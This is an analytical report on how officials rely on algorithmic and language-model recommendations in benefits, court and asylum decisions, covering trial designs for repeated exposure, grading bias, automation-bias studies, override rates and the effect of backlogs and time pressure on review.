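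A randomised trial can misestimate the effect of a full launch if referees' willingness to follow recommendations depends on how often they see them. Suppose a tool recommends denial 20 percentage points more often than referees would deny on their own. When a referee disagrees with the tool, she follows it 30 percent of the time, plus 0.4 percentage points for each percent of her earlier cases in which she saw its recommendation. In a trial that shows her the recommendation in half of her cases, she follows it in 50 percent of disagreements, and the estimated effect is 10 extra denials per 100 cases. After a full launch, she follows it in 70 percent of disagreements, and the effect is 14 extra denials per 100 cases. The trial missed more than a quarter of this effect, even though it was properly randomised. If she instead grew tired of the recommendations and followed them less as she saw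 more of them, the same trial would overstate the effect.

Randomising reviewers avoids this problem because some see every recommendation and others see none. Raji and Liu applied their models to the Wisconsin data and found that the choice between such designs could change the estimated effect by a factor of up to ten for one group of defendants, but hardly at all for another. These simulations rely on assumed behaviour, so they show only that the problem could be large.

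Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithm-assisted decisions and found that only 51, or 19 percent, dealt with how the algorithm's effect might change with repeated exposure or persist after its removal. The count is approximate because they used an AI research tool to find and sort the studies, and a single person checked the results. The median trial required 28 decisions from each person, a number that a referee who issues 20 decisions a week would pass in the second week.

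### Four effects of repeated exposure

Wang and Baiocchi separate a tool's initial effect from the changes that come with use. Let Y(past, now) be reviewers' average result at a given time, such as the percentage of their decisions that are correct. "Past" is 1 if they saw the recommendation in all their earlier cases and 0 if they saw it in none. "Now" is 1 if they see it in the present case and 0 if they don't. They define four effects as differences between these averages.

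The table shows invented results after six months. Reviewers who have never had the tool are right in 88 percent of cases, and those who have just received it are right in 96 percent. Reviewers who have had it throughout are right in 90 percent, and those who have just lost it are right in 84 percent.

| Effect | Symbol | Definition | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global: always having the tool, compared with never having it | τ | Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) | 90 − 88 = +2 |
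| Immediate: seeing it for the first time | δ | Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) | 96 − 88 = +8 |
| Habituation: long use, compared with first use | Δ | Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) | 90 − 96 = −6 |
| Skilling: losing it after long use, compared with never having had it | λ | Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) | 84 − 88 = −4 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects (τ = δ + Δ). In this example, the reviewers start in scenario A and gradually move to scenario B. A trial in the first week would measure a gain of 8 points, but only 2 of those points remain six months later.

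A negative habituation effect could mean that reviewers have begun to accept every recommendation, or that they have become so annoyed with the tool that they ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which, but the agreement rate would also help, since it rises in the first case and falls in the second. A negative skilling effect means that reviewers now decide worse on their own than colleagues who never had the tool, which matters whenever the system is down.

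A proposed staggered trial, called a stepped double wedge, is designed to estimate all four. The agency randomly assigns some reviewers to have the tool throughout and some never to have it. Others start without it and receive it at different times, and the rest start with it and lose it at different times. In month 4, for instance, the agency can compare people who have just received the tool with those who have had it since month 1 and those who are still waiting. Everyone is working in the same month, so a change in the law or a surge of claims doesn't distort the comparison.

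The staggered trial needs many reviewers. Six monthly periods produce 12 schedules, so an appeals office with 30 referees would have two or three people on each, and one unusually strict referee could distort the result. In the researchers' simulations of growing automation bias, the staggered trial needed about 175 reviewers to estimate the average effect better than case-by-case randomisation when past exposure mattered a lot, and about 3,700 when it mattered little. A small agency would probably do better to randomise cases, do so again after six months, and accept that it can't separate all four effects.

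Another affordable option is to give everyone the tool but keep hiding it in a random 5 percent of cases. This tracks the tool's influence on experienced users for as long as it is in service. But the comparison cases come from reviewers who are used to having help, so if the tool has made them worse at deciding without it, the method overstates its benefit. With the invented figures, the agency would compare 90 percent with about 84 and report a gain of 6 points, although the gain over never having bought the tool is 2 points.

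The formal framework covers tools that give a single recommendation and do not change during the trial. Wang and Baiocchi exclude large language models because these produce long text and may adapt to the user. The same comparisons can still be used for the outcome a draft decision proposes, provided the agency keeps the same model and instructions throughout, but they don't capture the influence of the draft's reasoning. Referees also talk to each other, and a warning about a bad draft can change how a colleague in another group behaves. If that is likely, the agency should randomise whole offices.

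### Accuracy tests by people who have read the draft

The same influence can distort a test of the tool's accuracy, because graders who read a draft first may adopt its answer.

Choi and colleagues asked four policy experts to assign topics to the paragraphs of interview transcripts. Each expert labelled one transcript alone and a different one with GPT-4's labels on the screen, which they had to check and correct. Every transcript got labels of both kinds, from different experts. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, but 44 percent of them matched the labels experts had assigned alone, while 71 percent matched the labels experts had assigned after seeing its suggestions. GPT-4 found 58 percent of the labels that experts assigned alone and 80 percent of those they assigned after seeing its suggestions.

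Schroeder and colleagues found a similar result in a larger experiment with 410 crowdworkers. They scored GPT-4 from 0 to 1 on a measure that combines the two kinds of accuracy. It scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had reviewed its suggestions. Both sets of labels were majority votes among five people, so adding graders did not remove the effect.

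The suggestions may have helped people notice labels they would have missed, in which case the higher score is partly deserved. The experiments can't separate this from deference, so the higher score is poor evidence that the model is right. Labelling is also more open-ended than many legal questions, and trained referees may resist suggestions better than crowdworkers do. Choi's experts also shifted a lot toward the suggestions, but there were only four of them.

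In the thousand cases, the tool is right 90 percent of the time, but its measured accuracy could vary with the method of grading. Graders who behave like the reviewers in scenario A would score it at 92 percent, and those in scenario B at 100 percent. Graders who decide each case blind would score it at only 80 percent, because they would count their own mistakes against it. If three blind graders decided each case by majority, as in the Los Angeles study, the score would be about 87 percent, assuming that the graders' errors are also independent. An agency with a target like Nevada's 90 percent could therefore pass or fail the same tool depending on whether graders read the draft before deciding the case. Graders should record their own outcome and reasons before they read it.

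## What studies have found about reliance on recommendations

No published trial yet appears to have compared how benefits or asylum officials decide live cases with and without a language model's recommended outcome. The nearest evidence comes from invented personnel decisions, debt collection files, child protection and medicine, and the results vary widely. Fewer than one in 20 civil servants followed an algorithm's advice in one Dutch experiment, while participants in another experiment agreed with nearly four in five of a language model's wrong answers. Much of this difference probably comes from the tasks researchers set and the evidence they let participants see.

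### Three Dutch experiments

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked people in the Netherlands to act as board members of an imaginary secondary school. The board had hired three teachers for a trial period and could keep only two. For each teacher, participants saw a short written assessment by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. Some participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the others read that consultants had. Everyone read that the scores were 95 percent accurate.

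The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to choose which source to believe. The researchers counted how many dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher.

| Experiment | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
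| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Chance could easily explain the small differences in the first two experiments. The civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the consultants, whereas automation bias would lead them to follow it more often.

The timing may explain this, since the Dutch government had resigned weeks earlier over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used an algorithm to pick out families for fraud checks. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when the researchers asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9 percent followed the algorithm and 8.8 percent followed the consultants, a gap that could be due to chance.

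The second and third experiments also tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. For some participants, the researchers gave the lowest-scoring teacher a Moroccan surname. In the second experiment, 12.3 percent of participants of Dutch descent dismissed her, compared with 8.6 percent when she had a typical Dutch name. This result is fairly weak, because it is significant only on a one-sided test and most of the difference came from participants who thought that consultants had produced the score (12.9 percent versus 6.2 percent). Among those who thought an algorithm had produced it, the figures were 11.6 and 10.6 percent, but the experiment was too small to establish that the source of the score made a difference.

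The pattern reversed among the civil servants, of whom 5.0 percent dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan name and 8.3 percent dismissed the one with the Dutch name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from other citizens for reasons unrelated to the scandal.

Everyone in these experiments saw a score, so the comparison with consultants can't measure influence. The figures do show, however, that at most 11.5 percent of participants in any algorithm group dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher because of the algorithm. The true share is presumably lower, since some would have dismissed her anyway.

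That limit is reassuring only for tasks like this one, where the evidence against the score was a few lines long and appeared next to it in the same table. That evidence was also an expert's opinion with reasons, while the score was a bare number. When an AI drafts a decision, its output includes findings and legal reasons, and the evidence against it may be one text message in a long file.

### Law students with the Default Assistant

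The Los Angeles trial of the Default Assistant comes closer to adjudication, because participants checked real files against legal requirements, some with a language model's help. It was court work, though, and the participants were law students, not court staff. Worledge and colleagues recruited 66 students for a four-hour session, starting with 80 minutes of training that they had designed with one of the court's attorneys. They then randomly assigned the students to work with or without the tool, in separate rooms. Each student reviewed 12 debt collection cases, with a limit of 10 minutes per case. Both groups had the same files and checklist, and the website marked any requirement that a student hadn't reached in time as "Satisfied".

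Students with the tool judged requirements correctly more often, by 5.3 percentage points, a relative gain of 6.0 percent. They also spent 12.8 seconds (25.9 percent) less on each requirement. These figures imply a little under six minutes per case without the tool and a little over four with it. The comparison uses 408 reviews, 204 from each group, which is about half of the 792 that 66 people reviewing 12 cases each would produce. The paper doesn't account for the rest.

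The table shows how often the students and the tool were right, separately and together.

| Requirement | Defective cases (of 204) | Students alone | Tool alone | Students with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 32 | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 18 | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 86% | 94% | 95% |
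| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Agreement to the debt | 0 | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 0 | 97% | 98% | 99% |

Averaged over the seven requirements, the students scored about 88 percent alone, the tool about 93 percent, and the two together about 94 percent. The combination beat the tool on six of the seven requirements, but the researchers did not show that the average margin of about one point was more than chance. The students could have gained most of the improvement by accepting every recommendation without reading it.

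Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the tool's mistakes, although they relied on it too much to some extent on most requirements. But the averages suggest that students also made new mistakes. Out of 1,428 findings, the tool got roughly 100 wrong, and the students who used it got about 90 wrong. If they corrected more than half of the tool's errors, they must have got about 40 findings wrong that the tool had right, either by rejecting a good recommendation or by running out of time.

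To approximate over-reliance, the researchers looked for cases in which a student with the tool accepted a wrong recommendation and a different student without it was right. They could not measure over-reliance directly because no student reviewed the same case both with and without the tool.

### How few defects there were

Only 89 of the 1,428 findings concerned a real defect, and two requirements had no defects. Someone who marked every finding "Satisfied" without reading the files would have scored about 94 percent, the same as the students with the tool. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether the tool helped students catch bad claims.

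Based on the published rates, students without the tool found about 67 of the 89 defects, and students with it found about 75. False alarms, in which a student rejected a requirement that the company had met, fell from roughly 140 to 75. About nine tenths of the improvement in accuracy therefore came from fewer false alarms. This helps companies whose papers are in order and saves the court from sending those papers back. The person being sued depends more on the reviewer finding defects, and the evidence that the tool helps with this is much weaker.

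Students with the tool found eight more defects than students without it, and six of the eight were requests for more money than the company's complaint allowed. Students with the tool found 12 of the 19 defects in the debtor's address, while those without it found 13. Both groups missed three of the six broken chains of ownership, which should have prevented any judgment.

The trial may also have understated how much the tool could help real court staff. Staff spend about four minutes on a case and don't have a standard checklist, so the students without the tool had better working conditions than staff do. However, the students were new to the work and used the tool for only one session. An experienced reviewer might notice more errors, or might have stopped looking for them. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study at the court, which could help settle this.

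### Social workers with a risk score

The trial by Grimon and Mills is the best evidence from real decisions by public agency staff, although its tool was a statistical risk score and not a language model. In a large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to read reports of suspected child abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. The tool gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of being placed in foster care within two years. From November 2020 to March 2022, teams could see the scores for a random selection of households. They wrote the score in their notes in at least 73 percent of the decisions where it was available.

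Hospital admissions for injuries were later 21 percent lower among children whose scores the teams could see. If the tool had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 7 times in 100, which falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also improved, and that result met the standard. The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not the method of combining them. The results are encouraging, but another trial would be valuable before anyone relies on the exact size of the benefit.

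The teams did not achieve this by following the score. They investigated about as many families as before, and children with high scores were no more likely to be investigated. But among children at the same level of risk, the teams investigated more of those who later came to harm and fewer of those who stayed healthy. The notes suggest that the score saved the teams some of the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could pay more attention to the present allegation and recent changes at home.

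This result makes influence harder to measure. An agency that compared only overall investigation rates, or how often teams agreed with the score, would have concluded that the tool had almost no effect. To find the effect, it would need to look at which decisions changed and what happened to the people involved.

Several features of the work probably helped. The algorithm used past records and did not take the current allegation into account. The team heard the full allegation read aloud before anyone looked up the score. The agency had also trained its workers with examples of cases where the score should not decide the outcome. For example, state law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history and the score is low.

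A referee with a draft decision is in a different position because Nevada's tool works from the same testimony and law that she has. Apart from her impression of the witnesses, she may have little information that the tool lacks. She also usually works alone, with no colleague to question a draft that leaves out an exhibit.

Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This estimate comes from modelling, because the algorithm did not decide alone for any group of families. They also found that the score reduced the very high rate at which teams investigated Black children with below-average risk. The size of this effect is very uncertain, because only 170 of the 4,681 children in the trial were Black and one of the groups compared may have had as few as 23 children.

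### Language models for judges, caseworkers and doctors

Some trials have given language models to practising professionals, but the largest did not focus on recommended outcomes. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. The first received an assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, the second received JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology, and the third received only the general course.

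Districts with more judges in the first group resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the gain was about 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3 percent of the average district's output. Appeals fell slightly, which suggests that the extra speed didn't reduce quality much. But appeals are an incomplete measure, because a party may not recognise a wrong decision or may not appeal it.

The judges mainly used JudgeGPT for legal research and help with writing. They chose what to ask and were not routinely given a proposed judgment. The trial is therefore good evidence that such tools can help a court work faster, but it provides little evidence about whether judges would defer to a recommended outcome. The targeted training led judges to use the tool about four times as much as judges who took the general course. It also led them to use it more for improving and summarising text and less for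 open-ended legal questions, where the answers take more work to verify.

At least one randomised trial has also involved caseworkers. According to *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on access to food assistance in the United States, a chatbot helped caseworkers answer factual questions when its answers were accurate. Answering questions about the rules is an important part of deciding a claim, but it doesn't involve weighing evidence.

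*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a medical experiment that measured reliance more directly. In it, 46 physicians gave 736 answers about cases both with and without a language model's help, and their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent with that help. When the model was right and a physician's own answer was wrong, the physician switched to the correct answer 64.3 percent of the time. When the model was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician kept the correct answer 64.6 percent of the time, an over-reliance rate of about 35 percent with a margin of error of roughly 14 points.

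The physicians resisted wrong advice 35 percent of the time when it came with a supporting citation and 92 percent of the time when it did not. Answers with citations may also have differed in other ways, but the result is a reason not to assume that a reviewer has checked a source just because the tool supplied one.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured how often people agreed with a model's answers, some of which were deliberately wrong. The participants were not officials deciding cases, and the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly. When the model gave a wrong answer with no explanation or sources, participants agreed with it 78.2 percent of the time. They agreed with its correct answers 67.2 percent of the time, apparently because the wrong ones sounded more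 plausible.

The 78 percent error rate overstates over-reliance, because the questions were so hard that more than half of the participants would probably have been wrong without any help. If they resembled the people in the pilot, the model's wrong answers reduced their accuracy from just under 50 percent to about 22 percent, a fall of at most 28 points. That is still a large effect for answers given without reasons. Participants also spent less time on the questions where the model was wrong, so they don't seem to have suspected that its answers needed checking.

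### Oversight of a biased tool

Preventing discrimination is one of the main reasons EU laws require human oversight of AI, and the European Commission has tested whether oversight achieves this. In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI system. The researchers followed the experiment with interviews and workshops.

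The Commission's accounts of the results differ in emphasis. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they followed the fair and the unfair system equally often. Both can be true if participants seldom followed either system. But EU Policy Lab (2025) also reported that the fair system reduced gender bias, so the advice must have changed at least some decisions, although it did not remove the effect of the participants' own prejudices.

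For an agency, the more troubling finding is that the professionals treated the two systems alike. They were free to reject biased advice but don't seem to have singled it out, perhaps because bias is rarely visible in a single case.

The experiment concerned private employers and banks, and nobody's job or loan depended on the answers. A benefits officer must also apply legal criteria that leave less room for personal preference than hiring does. Even so, an agency that relies on its reviewers to catch discrimination should have some evidence that they can catch it.

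### Override rates in running systems

The older systems below did not use language models, but they show how officials behave when they make real decisions with a tool that has become routine.

In 2014, Poland began using a computerised questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. Job centre staff could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme's legal basis in 2018, and the government ended it the following year.

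In Spain, the police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the system's score in about 95 percent of cases. Spain introduced a revised version of the system in 2025.

These figures have often been cited as evidence of rubber-stamping. In Poland's case the suspicion is reasonable, because a short questionnaire is unlikely to have placed more than 99 percent of people in the category an attentive official would have chosen. But neither agency appears to have published what its staff would have decided without the score.

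Kentucky's experience suggests that influence can also fade. According to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's account of research by Stevenson (2018), the state began requiring judges to consider risk scores in pretrial release decisions in 2011. Judges released more defendants at first, but the increase had almost disappeared within a few years. Judges were also more likely to accept a low score for a white defendant than a similar score for a Black defendant. The study compared outcomes before and after the reform, so other changes could have contributed to the results. If the pattern is right, a single override rate for the whole court would not have revealed it.

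Human review failed to prevent discrimination in the Dutch childcare scandal. The tax authority's algorithm used nationality as one of its criteria for flagging applications. Staff then examined the flagged files by hand and sometimes asked families for more information. They had more information than the algorithm and the chance to correct it, but their checks reinforced its bias. The Dutch data protection authority found that both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory. Many families were wrongly accused of fraud and had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and some went bankrupt.

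### Why the results differ

The main reason the studies disagree is probably how visible the contrary evidence was. The Dutch participants could read the case against the score in a few seconds, and about nine in ten rejected the score. In the language model experiment, participants saw a plausible answer to a hard question, with nothing on the screen to contradict it, and most accepted it. An appeals referee could be in either position. If Elena Ortega's text message is the only exhibit, the referee will probably notice that the draft ignores it. If the message is on page 41 of a scanned file, the referee is much more like the participants in the language model experiment.

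When a tool is usually right, reviewers get little practice in spotting its errors. Each student who used the Default Assistant saw about six wrong findings out of 84. An experiment with many deliberate errors can measure over-reliance more precisely, but its participants may become suspicious and check more than they would at work, so it may understate over-reliance in practice.

The kind of task matters too. The Default Assistant saved students about 30 percent or more of their time on requirements that involved searching several pages for a particular fact. On the chain of ownership, which takes more reasoning, it saved 18 percent, which could have been due to chance. None of the seven requirements involved deciding which of two witnesses to believe, so the favourable results from Los Angeles may not carry over to the many unemployment appeals and asylum claims that depend on that judgment.

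Questions of judgement also leave more room for influence, because officials disagree about them even without a tool. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, notes extreme differences between judges in asylum and immigration cases that courts had assigned to them at random. Recommendations could make such decisions more consistent, which would be an improvement for people whose claims now depend on which judge they are assigned. But they could also make the decisions consistently wrong, so greater consistency alone wouldn't show that the decisions had improved.

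It can be hard to say what counts as over-reliance. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) makes this point about discrimination, which European courts have mostly judged by context rather than by a fixed statistical measure. There may therefore be no agreed correct outcome against which to measure an overseer's error. An asylum agency has a similar problem whenever two competent caseworkers would reach different conclusions about the same account.

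Expertise protects against wrong recommendations less than one might hope. When wrong advice contradicted the physicians' correct answers, they gave up about a third of those answers. The social workers seem to have used their tool better, perhaps because they had important information that it lacked. One could reasonably expect a referee who questioned the witnesses to use recommendations better than an official who has only the papers, but no trial has compared the two.

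Higher stakes could make people more or less careful in reviewing recommendations. Participants who know that nobody will lose a benefit may take less care than a real official would, but they also have no queue of claimants waiting and no supervisor asking for more decisions. In the Colorado trial the stakes were very high and the results were good, but the teams had time to discuss each family aloud. The Polish and Dutch systems also affected people's livelihoods, and human review seems to have achieved very little in them.

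### What nobody has measured

The biggest gap in the research is the effect of full draft decisions. Most experiments give people a score, a label or a short answer, while Nevada's referees are to receive a draft with findings, legal reasons and an outcome. Such a draft could change the reasons in the signed decision even if it never changed who won. No published trial appears to have measured this in administrative cases.

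The experiments on over-reliance mostly test whether people accept a wrong answer rather than whether they notice evidence missing from a recommendation. To test the latter, an agency could take closed appeals, withhold one important exhibit from the tool, and give referees the resulting draft with the complete file. It could then compare their decisions with those of referees who had the same file and no draft.

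There is also very little evidence about how reliance changes over time. The law students used their tool for an afternoon's worth of cases, and the physicians answered about 16 questions each. JudgeGPT's trial followed real use for longer, but the judges chose when to consult the tool. It is still unknown whether a referee keeps checking the transcript after a year of mostly accurate drafts, and this may be the most important question for an agency that plans to use such a tool permanently.

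*Public administration meets artificial intelligence*, a proposal for a research programme, described biases between officials and algorithms as "under-investigated" in public bureaucracies. This is still true of language models that recommend outcomes. An agency can't look up its own over-reliance rate in the literature, and the rates from doctors and law students are at best a starting point for its own tests.

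## Checking what backlogs and time targets do to review

Officials decide real cases under pressure that reliance experiments mostly leave out. If an agency buys a tool to clear a backlog and plans around the promised savings, its reviewers may have too little time to check the tool's output.

### From the backlog to the signature

This can happen without anyone deciding that review should be weaker. The argument has five steps, and some have much better evidence than others:

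1. A backlog justifies the tool. The evidence for this is good. Nevada's appeals project began when tens of thousands of cases were waiting, and the Home Office presents its language models as a way to reduce the asylum backlog, according to Open Rights Group.
2. The expected saving enters a target, a budget or a staffing plan. This is an inference. An agency that has publicly promised to cut a three-hour task to five minutes can't easily ask for the same number of referees.
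3. Each case gets fewer minutes. This is simple arithmetic if officials must decide more cases in the same hours.
4. Checking gives way before other work does. This is mostly an inference too. A referee can't skip the hearing, because the parties are there. She can't skip the written decision either, which in Nevada is due within 30 days, according to The Nevada Independent. If she skips the exhibits, the signed decision looks exactly the same.
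5. Officials sign more wrong drafts. Experiments on time pressure have tested this step, with mixed results.

An invented example shows how a target can affect the review of evidence. Suppose a referee has 36 hours a week for her work after hearings. Each decision takes her three hours, with 100 minutes spent on the testimony and exhibits and 80 on legal research and writing, so she issues 12 decisions a week. A tool then cuts the 80 minutes to 20. If she still reviews all the evidence, each case takes two hours and she can issue 18 decisions. But if the agency expects each case to take one hour and sets a target of 36, she has only 40 minutes for evidence that used to take her 100.

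The agency may not notice that time pressure has weakened review. A referee with 40 minutes will probably find fewer faults and so make fewer corrections. Her manager could take the drop in corrections as proof that the tool is accurate, and raise the target again.

### Busy people and automated advice

In their classic review of experiments with automated aids, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. This is true of experts as well as novices, and practice alone doesn't cure it. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias.

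On this account, the referee's other tasks while the draft is on her screen matter as much as the length of the queue. She may have another hearing in ten minutes and a claimant on the phone. Sending her a memo about checking carefully would not give her more attention for the draft.

The conclusion about training may be too pessimistic. The Colorado child protection teams were trained not to always follow the risk score, and they seem to have used it well, although discussing each family aloud may have helped more than the training. A light workload doesn't guarantee careful review either. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have since found automation bias in people with only one task. One possible cause is that the output is hard to verify, as is a draft based on a long file.

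### Experiments with time limits

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants answered, saw the answer of a simulated recognition system that was right 92.3 percent of the time, then answered again.

With 2 seconds to answer, participants changed their answer in 17.7 percent of trials, compared with 14.8 percent when they had 10 seconds. Their first answers were also less accurate under pressure, which gave the system more mistakes to correct, so the higher rate doesn't show that pressure made them less critical. When the system was wrong, seeing its answer reduced their accuracy by 44 percent relative to their first answers in the 2-second trials and by 31 percent in the 10-second trials. That difference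 could be due to chance, because the system made only two errors at each time limit.

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. Each time, they judged half the images under a time limit. They gave up an accurate judgement for a wrong AI estimate at a rate of about 7 percent. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger and drew the experts' answers closer to the AI's. The AI still improved their estimates overall and offset some of the harm from time pressure.

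The pathology result concerns errors in a percentage, which can be large or small. It may therefore apply better to the amount of an overpayment than to the yes-or-no question of whether Elena Ortega had good cause to quit, which decides whether benefits are allowed or denied.

Other results conflict. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that time pressure reduced appropriate use of AI advice and slightly lowered accuracy. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* found in an experiment that people did not depend more on automation when they were pressed for time. But that system was right only 85 percent of the time and participants were more accurate without it, so they had good reason not to depend on it. Earlier experiments with much tighter time limits found more dependence.

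Some of the disagreement may come from whether people see the AI's recommendation before or after making their own decision. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) compares two earlier experiments and suggests that people under pressure are more likely to keep whichever answer came first, the AI's or their own. The face matching results don't fit this pattern, since participants answered first and still changed their answers more often under pressure. But they had only glimpsed the faces and may not have trusted their first answers much.

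If the pattern holds for adjudication, a hurried referee would tend to keep the draft's outcome unless she had formed a view at the hearing. A caseworker who decides from papers alone and starts with the AI's output would not have formed a view before seeing it.

These experiments impose a time limit and measure the answers, so they don't show what people stop doing when they run short of time. A user study in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) comes closer. Participants who worked with language models often checked intermediate results early in the session, for instance by redoing calculations. In the second half they hurried to finish and checked less, while their trust in the system grew. Those who were tired or short of time often accepted results without checking them. This supports the fourth step, that checking is the first thing people cut. But the observation comes from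 a single session, and some participants may have checked less because they had learned which outputs they could safely leave unchecked.

### What a hurried court missed without AI

Human review can be superficial even when an agency uses no AI tool. The best figures come from courts. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt collection cases in which the Superior Court of Los Angeles County had entered judgment for the company that bought the debt. Defendants respond to only 6 percent of debt collection cases there, so usually nobody outside the court checks the company's papers for faults.

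In 4 percent of the cases, a major defect should have prevented any judgment, for example because the company had sued too late. In 10 percent, the court should have awarded less money, and in 32 percent it should have required the company to amend its papers first. The sample included 92 requests for judgment (the paper gives the number as 96 in one place). Six of these had defects that should have prevented judgment, and the court rejected none of them.

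Staff are supposed to verify more than a dozen requirements in each case, but they spend an average of about four minutes on it, compared with 14.1 minutes for the researchers' own auditors. The researchers estimated the staff average from the weekly number of requests and the attorney hours available, so it doesn't show how review time varies between cases.

The court's staff review up to 30,000 such requests a year. At four minutes each, this takes 2,000 hours, and at 14.1 minutes it would take 7,050. Assuming a full-time employee works 1,700 hours a year, the difference is about three people, which is surprisingly few for the largest trial court in the country. The true number may be lower, because the auditors were law students and experienced staff would probably work faster.

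The Default Assistant would not close this gap by itself. If it saved the auditors 25.9 percent of their time, as it did for law students in the trial, a careful review would take about 10.4 minutes per case, or 5,200 hours a year, which is still more than two and a half times the hours the court spends now. Where review is already this brief, an agency can use a tool to save staff time or to help bring review up to a proper standard, but it probably can't do both.

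Lack of time doesn't fully explain the court's results. Students who worked without the tool took a little under six minutes per case, yet they rejected about 8 of 11 cases with defects that should have prevented judgment. Two extra minutes per case are unlikely to explain why they rejected so many when the court rejected none of six. The students also had a checklist, which the court lacks, and were more willing to reject cases. They wrongly found a defect of this kind in 18 percent of the cases that had none. An agency might therefore see little improvement if it gave reviewers more time without changing their habits and forms.

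### What the agencies' figures show

The UK has two main asylum backlogs, one of people waiting for the Home Office's first decision and one of people who have appealed (University of Oxford's Migration Observatory, *The UK's asylum backlog*, 2026).

The UK asylum backlog stood at 40,168 people at the end of June 2026, down 77 percent from a peak of 175,457 three years earlier, according to the Home Office's *How many people are in the UK asylum system?* (2026). The department credits more decision-makers and their improved productivity, among other factors, and doesn't mention AI.

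The timing also suggests that AI played a small part. The backlog had fallen to about 91,000 by the end of June 2025, so more than 60 percent of the decline came before the department gave all its decision-makers the policy search tool that July. Over the next year, 115,872 people received a first decision, about the same number as in the year before, according to EIN, an immigration law website. The tool may still have saved time if there were fewer caseworkers or harder cases.

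The appeals backlog grew from 6,319 cases in June 2022 to a record 90,341 in June 2026. The later figure comes from *UK asylum appeals backlog climbs to new record high* (Jones, 2026). Open Rights Group warns that overstretched caseworkers may rely too heavily on AI and pass errors on to the courts, and one could read the growing backlog as proof of this.

The Migration Observatory's *Asylum hotel numbers remain high as asylum processing cuts one backlog* gives a simpler explanation for the growth, attributing it to more first decisions and a higher share of refusals. Refusals rose from 46,000 in 2024 to about 80,000 in 2025, an increase of 74 percent. If the same proportion of refused applicants appealed, new appeals would also rise by 74 percent, even with no change in the quality of decisions. The share of appeals that succeed would be better evidence of quality than the number waiting.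 Even if quality were poor, AI would not necessarily be the cause, because the main decision-making units were missing their quality target long before the summary tool reached every caseworker.

In Nevada, by contrast, the pandemic backlog had subsided before the tool was ready. The original reason for hurrying has mostly gone, so the agency could let referees keep much of the time they save. State senator Skip Daly's worry would still apply. "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it," he told The Nevada Independent.

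The US Social Security Administration reports the clearest rise in output per person. Ortis, the agency's head of disability adjudication, writes in a letter to its partners, *70th Anniversary of the Social Security Disability Insurance Program*, that examiners now clear 13 percent more cases a week and administrative law judges complete nearly 20 percent more a day. First decisions arrive 40 days sooner than in January 2025. If working hours haven't changed, examiners spend about 12 percent less time on each case and judges about 17 percent less.

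The letter doesn't attribute these gains to AI. It mentions a scheme that has expedited more than 150,000 cases, and the extra output could also come from easier cases or less paperwork. It gives no figure for the quality of the decisions, so it doesn't show whether officials saved time by eliminating unnecessary work or by reading less.

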